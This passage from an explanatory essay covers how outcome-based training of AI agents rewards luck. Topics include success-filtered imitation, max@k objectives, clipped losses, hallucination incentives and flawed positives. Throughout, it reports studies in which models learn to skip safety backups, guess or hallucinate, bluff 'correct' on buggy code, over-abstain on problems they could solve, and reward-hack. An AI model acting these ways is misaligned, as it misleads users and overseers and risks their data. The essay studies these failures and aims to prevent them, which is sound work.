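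Language-model agents would add another difficulty, because a replay keeps the original's luck only while the two are in the same situation, and a language model's situation includes every word it has written so far. After one changed sentence, the replay might never match the original again. It would then draw new luck at every later step, and much less of the noise would cancel.

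## When does more data fail to cancel luck?

Luck averages out over enough runs, however noisy an agent's rewards are, if training counts every run and the score measures what matters. Developers often deliberately break the first condition by training an agent to imitate only the runs that succeeded. The agent then never sees cases where the same actions ended badly. Collecting ten times as many runs would give it ten times as many successes to copy, but the failures would still be left out.

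### Imitating the runs that ended well

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It takes a certain action with probability π, that action succeeds with probability p, and the agent's overall success rate is p̄. Among the successful runs, the share that took the action is

π × p / p̄

A model that imitates those runs perfectly takes the action with the same probability, so actions that succeed more often than average become more common.

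This can work well. In the earlier example, sound reasoning was right 90% of the time and faulty reasoning was right 60% of the time. Training the model to imitate the right answers raises the share of sound reasoning from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 60%. If the developer then samples new answers from the improved model and trains it on the right ones, the share rises to 69%.

In the server example, the effect of imitation depends on which runs count as successes. Suppose the agent skips the backup half the time. If every run in which the data survives counts as a success, one round of imitation reduces skipping only from 50% to 49.5%, and it would take 146 rounds to get below 5%. If the developer instead keeps the best-scoring 40% of runs, the agent skipped the backup in all of them, and after one round of imitation it never makes a backup.

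*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains this difference in general terms. It traces failures that come from relying on luck to a mismatch between the success criterion and what the developer wants. When the two match, imitating successful attempts improves the policy cautiously, and the main danger is that the policy hardly changes when actions have little influence on success.

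### A gamble that unlimited data can't fix

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied a family of methods that includes Decision Transformer. These methods train a model on a fixed record of past runs to predict each action from the situation and the total reward the run went on to earn. A developer then asks for a high reward, and the model takes the kind of action that usually came before a reward that high.

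In the main example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The safe action always yields 1. One gamble yields 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. A second gamble never yields exactly 1, so it doesn't affect the calculation. The recorded runs come from an agent that picked each action a third of the time.

A developer asks for a reward of 1. Of all the recorded runs, a third took the safe action and earned 1, and a sixth took the first gamble and earned 1. So a third of the runs that earned 1 had gambled, and a model that copies them gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is

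1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

when it could have had 1 every time. More data only fixes the share of gambles more precisely at one third.

Collecting new runs from the trained model would help, even though adding more old runs doesn't. If the developer let the new model act, kept the runs that earned 1 and trained on those, the share of gambles would fall from a third to a fifth, and a second round would reduce it to a ninth. But these methods appeal to developers because they can train a model without having it act, which matters when trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

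Paster and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an agent asked for a result reliably achieves it if and only if knowing the result would give you no extra information about how chance events turned out in the recorded runs. A reward of 1 does not meet this condition, because if you know that a gambler earned 1, you also know that the gamble paid off. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem, and the corrected version covers only agents that remember the whole run so far.

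### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's reward with the average reward of similar runs. It has three phases:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, and training penalises the first network whenever a run's cluster helps with that prediction. Training also rewards the first network when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise it could put every run into one cluster.
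2. Another network learns the average reward in each cluster, and every run in the cluster gets that average as its label.
3. A model learns to predict actions as before, but from the label instead of the run's own reward.

ESPER's clusters must contain no information about luck, whereas the summary of later events in Mesnard and colleagues' hindsight baseline had to contain no information about the action. Ideally, each cluster in the gambling example holds runs with the same action. A winning gamble is then labeled −2.5, and a developer who asks for 1 gets the safe action.

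The experiments compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates how much reward each action yields on average. The highest possible average score is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who always dropped tiles there, relying on that mistake. The 0.8 figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues write elsewhere that asking for a high reward never earned more than 0.2 on average in this game, and a simpler network they trained the same way scored 0.24.

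The sliding-tile game 2048 is the most direct test of whether more data helps. Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, whereas ESPER came closer to the reward the developer had asked for.

ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues warn that it may fail where this is difficult. Driving is hard to model because so much depends on other drivers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) avoid modelling the environment and instead estimate how much each new event changes the predicted final reward. In predictable stretches, their method targets a high reward only up to the next uncertain moment, which leaves less time for luck to build up. In uncertain stretches, it ignores rewards and copies an expert driver. In a driving simulator, it beat strong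 rival methods by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that asking for a high reward recovers the best policy only under strong assumptions, including that the environment is nearly deterministic.

### Training language-model agents on their successes

Many developers of language-model agents use rejection sampling fine-tuning, which selects on success. They have a model attempt many tasks, discard the runs that fail a check, and train a model on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard way to train such agents, and *FailForge* (2026) reports that most training pipelines for coding agents keep only verified runs. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three set-ups and kept the 40,820 runs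 that passed every automatic test, about a quarter of the total.

This problem is often less serious for code than the gambling example suggests, because a program that passes its tests today will usually pass them tomorrow. Luck matters more where the tests don't check. For example, an agent might overwrite a file without keeping a copy and still end up with a working program. That run stays in the training set as an example to follow, while runs in which the same habit ruined the program are filtered out.

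Imitating every run would usually be worse than imitating only filtered runs. In an experiment in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the original model averaged 0.405 across several benchmarks. Training on unfiltered runs cut this to 0.205, and training on filtered runs raised it slightly to 0.421. Imitation trains a model to copy failures along with successes, so a failure is useful only if the training method can mark it as a failure.

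Some developers filter on more than the result. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four answers to each question and favoured questions on which the answers agreed, to avoid keeping lucky guesses. This is a sensible check for questions with many possible answers, because independent guesses at them seldom agree. It would do little on the server, where four runs that all skip the backup have a 92% chance of all ending well. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a critic model to judge individual steps, so an agent can learn from the good parts of failed runs. A similar critic could remove reckless steps from successful runs, if it recognised them.

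Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't select on success, because it uses failed runs as well as successful ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also trains on losing gambles. Both methods can still go wrong if the score leaves out losses.

### When only the best attempt counts

Developers sometimes sample several answers and use only the best. They may then measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or, for graded scores, max@k, the average of the highest score among k attempts.

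Suppose a model can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. One gamble averages 0.75, so the sure 1 is better. The best of two gambles already averages 1.31, and the best of eight averages

3 × (1 − 0.75⁸) ≈ 2.7

while the best of eight sure payments is still 1. A model trained on max@8 will therefore learn to gamble, and more data will teach it to do so more reliably.

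That is the right lesson if failed attempts do no harm. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one scientific or engineering problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts at each. One problem was to write a fast program for a chip. The fastest human version took 1,371 microseconds, and the model's best took 1,161. The average quality of the attempts doesn't matter, because nobody will use the trained model or any attempt but the best.

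A failed clean-up can't be discarded in the same way. If an agent skips the backup in eight clean-ups, there is a 15% chance that at least one destroys data, but the best of the eight will almost certainly score 10.

The training formula shows where the loss goes. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, build on a version in which an attempt earns credit

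max(0, r − W)

where r is its own score and W is the best score among k − 1 other attempts. An attempt that scores 0 and one that scores −1,000 both earn nothing if another attempt did better.

People usually train this way to encourage exploration. Takashiro and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only for correct final answers has trouble discovering new lines of reasoning. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, argue that rewarding single attempts makes models take conservative actions and converge on a mediocre strategy. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that an ordinary training step can make the best action less likely, while a sufficiently risk-seeking step always makes it more likely. But that proof assumes each action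 has one fixed reward, and when luck affects rewards, the action with the highest score may be a bad gamble.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates risk-taking with a simple problem. A model aims at a point on a line but misses by a random amount. The reward rises up to the point 1 and is zero beyond it. As k, the number of attempts, grows, the best aim moves closer to 1, because more attempts can overshoot as long as one lands just short of it.

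Walder and Karkhanis also trained the model Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems. Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered the chance that a single answer was right from 22.2% to 20.7%. They recommend changing k during training, which improved both measures in their experiments.

It would be easy to read that fall as proof that the model had learned to gamble, but these answers were simply right or wrong. For any one problem, the approach with the best chance of succeeding once also has the best chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain the fall differently. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, pass@k training multiplies that problem's influence by

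k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 8, this is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, improving on hard problems can make it worse at easier ones. The preference for gambles appears only with graded scores, as in the choice between a sure 1 and a possible 3.

Training on the best attempt can also misplace credit. The simplest method gives all k attempts the score of the best one, so training reinforces weak answers because they appeared alongside a strong one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this hitchhiking. The problem is the same as in Alice's football match, with the other attempts corresponding to Megan.

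*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that learning the best policy for max@k, where only the best of k attempts counts, takes about k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. This is because small chances of a large reward now matter and are hard to estimate. The paper also shows that repeating the same action isn't always best. Suppose a safe action almost always gives a reward of ½ and a risky one gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. With two attempts, the better reward averages about 0.5 for two safe actions, 0.44 for two risky ones, and 0.625 for one of each.

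Many agents get only one attempt. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) calls pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, "the deployment metric" and keeps it as the training objective. It encourages exploration by preserving the influence of rare correct answers. For work that must succeed every time, pass^k measures the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### Contests that only the winner profits from

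A contest with one prize rewards gambling in much the same way. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. A proper scoring rule grades their forecasts, but only the higher scorer wins the prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

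The best forecaster in a competition may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win.

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to forecast American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modelled the other entrants' likely forecasts as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

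Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast scores 1 minus the square of its error. If the event happens, Alice scores 0.75, Bob 0.99 and Charlie 0.19, which gives Alice a 38.7% chance of the prize. She has the same chance if it doesn't happen, while Bob and Charlie each average 30.7%. She now does best by reporting honestly, but one of the two worse forecasters still wins most of the time.

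Witkowski and colleagues handle many independent events by holding one lottery per event and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster is then almost certain to win eventually, though it can take a very long time. According to Frongillo and colleagues, the original guarantee needed about a million events to pick a nearly best forecaster out of 100. By comparison, the 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Frongillo and colleagues prove that far fewer than a million events are enough, and propose another rule that needs even fewer. Under that rule, a forecaster may gain by shading her forecasts, but only slightly.

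A leaderboard of AI agents can reward luck even if no agent is trying to win. Suppose one agent always makes a backup and seven never do, and a developer picks the agent with the highest total score. After 50 clean-ups each, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the seven has lost nothing and comes first. After 200 clean-ups, the chance falls to 12%, so more data helps. But if 1,000 agents never made backups instead of seven, one of them would almost certainly still be first after 200 clean-ups.

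### Losses that stop at zero

A developer might decide that the server agent's score can't fall below zero, perhaps to stop one lost database from dominating a training update. A run that destroys data then scores 0 instead of −1,000, and skipping the backup averages

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8

against 8 for backing up. Here the developer has kept every run and isn't picking winners, but a million more clean-ups would only bring the average closer to 9.8. Luck still averages to zero. The error in the measure doesn't, and it comes to 20 points a run, which is the 1,000 points that the limit hides multiplied by the 2% chance of a loss.

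A limit below zero can also cause this. Since 9.8 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, the agent will learn to skip backups unless a loss can subtract more than 90 points. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO causes a similar problem.

Pass-or-fail grading also limits how much a loss can lower the score, since a clean-up that misses its deadline and one that destroys the company's records both score zero. With the figures used so far, backing up would still score higher, passing 99% of the time against 98% for skipping. But if backups overran the deadline in three runs out of 100 instead of one, skipping would pass more often, even though backing up would still be worth about 7.8 points a run to the company and skipping −10.2.

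## What have language models learned from being graded on results?

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Losses stop at zero here too, so a model trained to do well on such tests should learn to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why language models still make up plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

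Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, so it is better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero and no worse when p is zero. On 100 four-option questions, a model guessing at random would average 25 points, compared with 0 for answering "I don't know" every time. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because some searches fail and guessing still raises the expected score when they do.

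Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while developers' main tests reward guessing.

Any single right guess is luck, but guessing raises a model's average score when a test scores a wrong answer the same as an honest "I don't know". A longer test makes it more certain that a model that guesses will outscore one that admits when it doesn't know.

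These errors begin before any grading, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty in these cases, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

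### How large should the penalty be?

The obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses m, and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × m

which is above zero only if p is greater than m / (1 + m). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a developer should therefore set the penalty at

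m = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would make the expected score from answering positive at any confidence above two-thirds.) A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

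The server example fits the same formula. Compared with backing up, skipping the backup either gains 2 points or loses 1,008. That is a penalty of 504 points for each point gained, so the break-even risk is again about 1 in 500.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the question, as some human exams do. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but that harm varies by use. A stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be fair, because the model can adjust to it.

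### Training models to admit that they don't know

Such penalties can do much good only if models have some way of telling when they are likely to be wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that they often do. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model scores every possible first word before it writes anything, so they compared the highest-scoring word that would start an answer with the highest-scoring word that would start an admission like "I don't know". This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and dataset. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average.

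Parts of the network that favour answering tended to act early, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did. The models therefore had information they weren't using. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare training methods, so their experiment can't show that grading caused this.

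*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward directly. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing earlier changes, earns an amount c in between. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above c. Setting c to 0.8 creates the same incentive as a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer.

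On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time. With c = 0.8, that figure fell to 8.9%, while the share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In its reasoning, a model trained the ordinary way wrote "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1", while one trained the new way said it wasn't confident and declined to answer.

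This is a large improvement, though the cautious model still answered too often by the standard of its own reward. The ordinary model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8%. When it answered, it was right at most two-thirds of the time, but under its reward, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

Even this result required a new training method, because the ordinary ones often failed. In a maze, the agent could try to reach a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. When the safe square earned 0.4, GRPO produced an agent that went there every time. With RLOO, a similar method, the agent ignored the safe square when it earned 0.1 and gave up on the goal at every reward tested from 0.3 upwards. Once nearly every run ends the same way, the method has almost no differences between runs to learn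 from, much as an agent that has stopped making backups can't relearn the habit.

Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

instead of the average reward. A logarithm falls more and more steeply as a probability nears zero, so the rarer successes become, the more each one counts. In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move can't be undone, this method increased successes and reduced errors together.

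### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can be right without deserving credit, most simply by guessing. It can also reach the right answer through a long argument with an invalid step, and a grader that checks only the answer will accept this "flawed positive". In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models answer mathematics problems and used a fourth, Qwen3-32B, to look for errors in the reasoning behind the right answers. It found errors in 20–40% of the right answers, depending on which model had written them.

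They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on right-or-wrong rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers were still flawed positives throughout training. In another run, they treated flawed positives as wrong answers, and the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can seldom produce a fully sound solution and a shortcut at least leads it to right answers. They conclude that flawed positives hinder training later, because the reward keeps reinforcing shortcuts the model no longer needs.

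Their method, also called FAPO, gives 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each score with the average of its group, so flawed positives are encouraged while wrong answers outnumber sound ones and discouraged once sound answers are more common. Nobody has to choose when to switch. Suppose a group of eight contains one sound answer, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The average is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so a flawed positive is half a point above it. If a later group has five sound answers, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5 and a flawed positive is half a point below it.

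For a model with 32 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 29.5% to 33.5% on the 2025 ones. The flawed share of right answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 problems. It fell much less, from 45.7% to 42.0%, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that are easier to guess because they are multiple-choice.

The evidence for the gains in accuracy is stronger than the evidence for the drop in flaws. Qwen3-32B both labeled the data used to train the error detector and measured how many flaws remained, so the new model may partly have learned to avoid only the errors that Qwen3-32B can detect. People checked only 20 right answers per test from each model, and found flaws in 15 of 60 from the ordinary model and 9 of 60 from the new one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

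Not every flawed positive is due to luck. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get most other questions wrong, but a model that skips a necessary step might still get the right answer every time on a certain type of problem. Testing on more problems of that type would reveal the guessing but not the skipped step.

### Do answer-only rewards improve reasoning?

Wen and colleagues proved that models graded on results should learn to reason soundly, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. To test this on real models, they counted an attempt as successful only if a judge model accepted the reasoning as well as the answer. The judge checked each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its verdicts by hand.

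Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. When only the answer had to be right, the original model caught up if both had enough attempts at each problem. When the reasoning had to be right too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Many of the original model's correct answers had come from bad reasoning. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems and not at all on a set with many physics questions.

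Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and tracked the model's reasoning. The share of right answers backed by sound reasoning began to rise almost at once and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

This is compatible with the constant 30% in the FAPO experiment, even setting aside that the two teams used different models and judges. A model can reason well more often while the same share of its right answers has flawed reasoning. Suppose training raises accuracy from 20% to 60% while that share stays at 30%. Right answers with sound reasoning then increase from 14% to 42% of all attempts, but right answers with flawed reasoning, which are also rewarded, increase from 6% to 18%.

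Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measure two properties of a model's reasoning other than its correctness. The first is whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and measure how likely the model is to give its final answer immediately. If that answer is as likely after the first few words as at the end, the remaining text made no difference. The second is whether the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. They delete the answer from the text and show the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without it. If its two replies match, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

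Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. After training, the model's answer depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them, and the reasoning was less sufficient to determine the answer in 17. Dependence and sufficiency both rose reliably only for puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

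For comparison, they also trained models to answer without writing any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned. On puzzles where at least one measure was high, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. So the models that reasoned seem to have learned to solve the first group of puzzles without relying much on the reasoning they wrote.

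The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a valid proof of it. Wen and colleagues' judge would accept the proof, while Yu and colleagues would find that the answer didn't depend on it. The tasks also differ, since a model is unlikely to solve a hard competition problem without working through it, but a small model can apparently learn to solve some grid puzzles without doing so.

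The puzzles also show where the proof stops applying. In the earlier example, training favoured sound reasoning because it was right 90% of the time and faulty reasoning only 60%. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, both kinds might be right 75% of the time. Each would then have an average advantage of zero, and rewarding only the answer would not improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, for instance when a model has learned a false pattern that happens to give right answers.

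Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was for eight puzzles on which both measures had been close to zero. They had the model imitate a stronger model's worked explanations, with the final answers left out, and then trained it on results as before. With the larger sets of explanations, both measures rose and accuracy reached roughly 50–63%, compared with a plateau of about 30% without explanations. The second remedy, adding either measure to the reward, also worked, and accuracy stayed about the same.

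### A checker and a lottery with the same average

The graders above can all recognise a right answer, but some graders can't. Suppose a model has to say whether a computer program is correct. If it answers that the program has a bug, it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm the failure. But no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct in general, so a grader that relies on tests will accept "correct" for any program whose bug the tests miss.

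Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns when an unverified claim and a verified one compete for reward. On a program with a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff, and it always earns an amount b. Answering "buggy" with an example of a failure is an honest attempt. It earns r if the example works and nothing if it doesn't. If the model's examples work with probability p, an attempt is worth p × r on average, so it beats the bluff when

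pr / b > 1

An honest attempt can fail even though trying was a good decision, whereas a bluff never has a bad result despite being a bad decision. The threshold is how much a developer has to reward honest attempts to make up for the ones that fail.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, because a computer can check these exactly. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. If it does, the model can give a proof. If it doesn't, the model can list everything that does follow, and the computer checks that the list is complete and doesn't include the statement. To imitate the problem with programs, the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for the claim "it follows" even without a valid proof.

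They compared two ways of rewarding the honest answer, "it doesn't follow". With the checker, the model received r only if its list was valid. With the lottery, it received r at random, with a probability equal to the share of its lists that were valid before training (77% in the main experiment). At the start, an honest answer therefore received the same reward on average under both, but under the lottery a careless list was as likely to be rewarded as a perfect one.

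The table shows how often the model still answered honestly at the end of training when a puzzle had no valid proof. At the start, it did so about 99% of the time.

| pr/b at the start | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Under both rewards, the model stayed mostly honest above the threshold and learned to bluff far below it. The results differed at 0.95, just below the threshold. Honest answers became rarer in every run there, falling to 6% in one checked run, but they then recovered in all four checked runs and in none of the lottery runs.

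### Why the checked runs recovered

At a ratio of 0.95, a valid list earned about 0.74, so an honest attempt was worth 0.57 on average and a bluff 0.6. Training therefore favoured bluffing at first. But the checker also rewarded valid lists over invalid ones, so the model's lists improved. Once more than about 81% of them were valid, an honest attempt was worth more than a bluff. The share of valid lists eventually reached 86–87%, and the model became honest again.

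The title calls this a race because the model has to get better at honest attempts before it stops making them, since it can't improve at something it never tries. At a ratio of 0.80, about 97% of lists would have had to be valid, which was too high to reach in time. At 0.93, the requirement was 83%, and the outcome depended partly on chance. One checked run recovered at that ratio, but another that had looked much the same through the first 30 steps was only 35% honest when training ended.

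The lottery rewarded good and bad attempts alike, so its rewards carried no information about an attempt's quality, even if they were right on average. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran the checker on the lottery runs, without using its verdicts as rewards. In the two lottery runs above the threshold, where honest attempts stayed common, 77% of lists were valid at the end, the same as before training. In the matching checked runs, 86% and 87% were valid. So the model did not get worse at the task under the lottery, but it didn't learn to do it better either.

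Before the runs on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 had finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered fully, but they ended at 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs. Across all nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs ended mostly honest, while every lottery run collapsed.

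The recoveries suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it later. On the harder puzzles, a model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest at the ratio where the untrained model fell to 4–15%. Where both answers can be checked, as in these puzzles, never rewarding unproved claims is even simpler. Models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

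The threshold also depends on the training method. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that if they had kept it, the main model would have continued to make honest attempts as long as r was larger than b, even if bluffing earned a higher average reward. The distortion would favour honesty here, though the same distortion could teach the server agent to skip backups.

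The collapsed models' internal activity still differed between puzzles that had a valid proof and puzzles that didn't. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple detector to the main model's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. In all ten collapsed versions of that model, the same detector still ranked a random puzzle with a valid proof above a random puzzle without one at least 92% of the time. "Bluffing" is a fair word for what the model learned, because its answers no longer reflected this difference.

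It is unknown how far this carries over to larger systems. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted 200 steps at most, and the only tasks were the logic puzzles, short Python programs and school mathematics. Many of the measured limits come from only one run each, and only the logic puzzles had a lottery for comparison. For the programs, the results show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2. The rule did hold in one respect, since no run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end of training in any of the seven combinations of model and task.

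### Do these habits spread?

In these experiments, the models applied what they had learned to cases where it was wrong. A model that learned only which particular answers were rewarded would do little harm elsewhere.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw this in both directions. Training on programs without a bug rightly made the answer "correct" more likely, but this carried over to programs with bugs, so a model could drift towards bluffing at first even when honest attempts earned more reward. At a ratio of 1.25, one code model's recognition of bugs fell from 66% to zero before rising to 39%. At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was so high that the models began to report them in correct programs too. Two code models that had accepted 80% and 74% of correct programs before training accepted only 45% and 52% afterwards. In a run on buggy programs alone, the model stopped accepting any correct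 program within 30 steps.

They describe the process in the logic puzzles as if training had shifted a single bias shared by all of them. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the model's current success rate, counted mainly on items where it still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from items on which the unverified claim is true. This pull fades as the model settles on the right answer to those items, which is why runs just above the threshold dip and then recover.

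Caution can spread in the same way. In the third task, a small model answered school mathematics problems. It lost points for wrong answers and scored zero for "I don't know". It was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so by the formula above the break-even penalty was 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3 points. When trained with four times that penalty, it learned to say "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems. These included every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although it would have lost nothing by answering them.

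All of this happened within one kind of task. Whether a habit spreads to other kinds may depend on how the model succeeded, including whether it was lucky or exploited the grader. An agent that skips a backup and loses nothing was lucky. An agent that scores well by deleting needed files, under the grader that checks only disk space, has exploited a flawed measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The exploit works on every rerun, but that doesn't prove intent, since a model can stumble on a loophole and have it reinforced. Reasoning that mentions the grader would be some evidence of intent.

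Guessing belongs to both categories, but bluffing about a buggy program involves no chance when training rewards it every time.

A model can learn to cheat even when it is trained only on runs with honest results. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They had a model attempt tasks under instructions that encouraged reward hacking, removed every attempt that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without those instructions. The model then hacked more often than before. The remaining attempts had honest results, but their reasoning contained more discussion of hacking than usual, and the model learned from that reasoning too.

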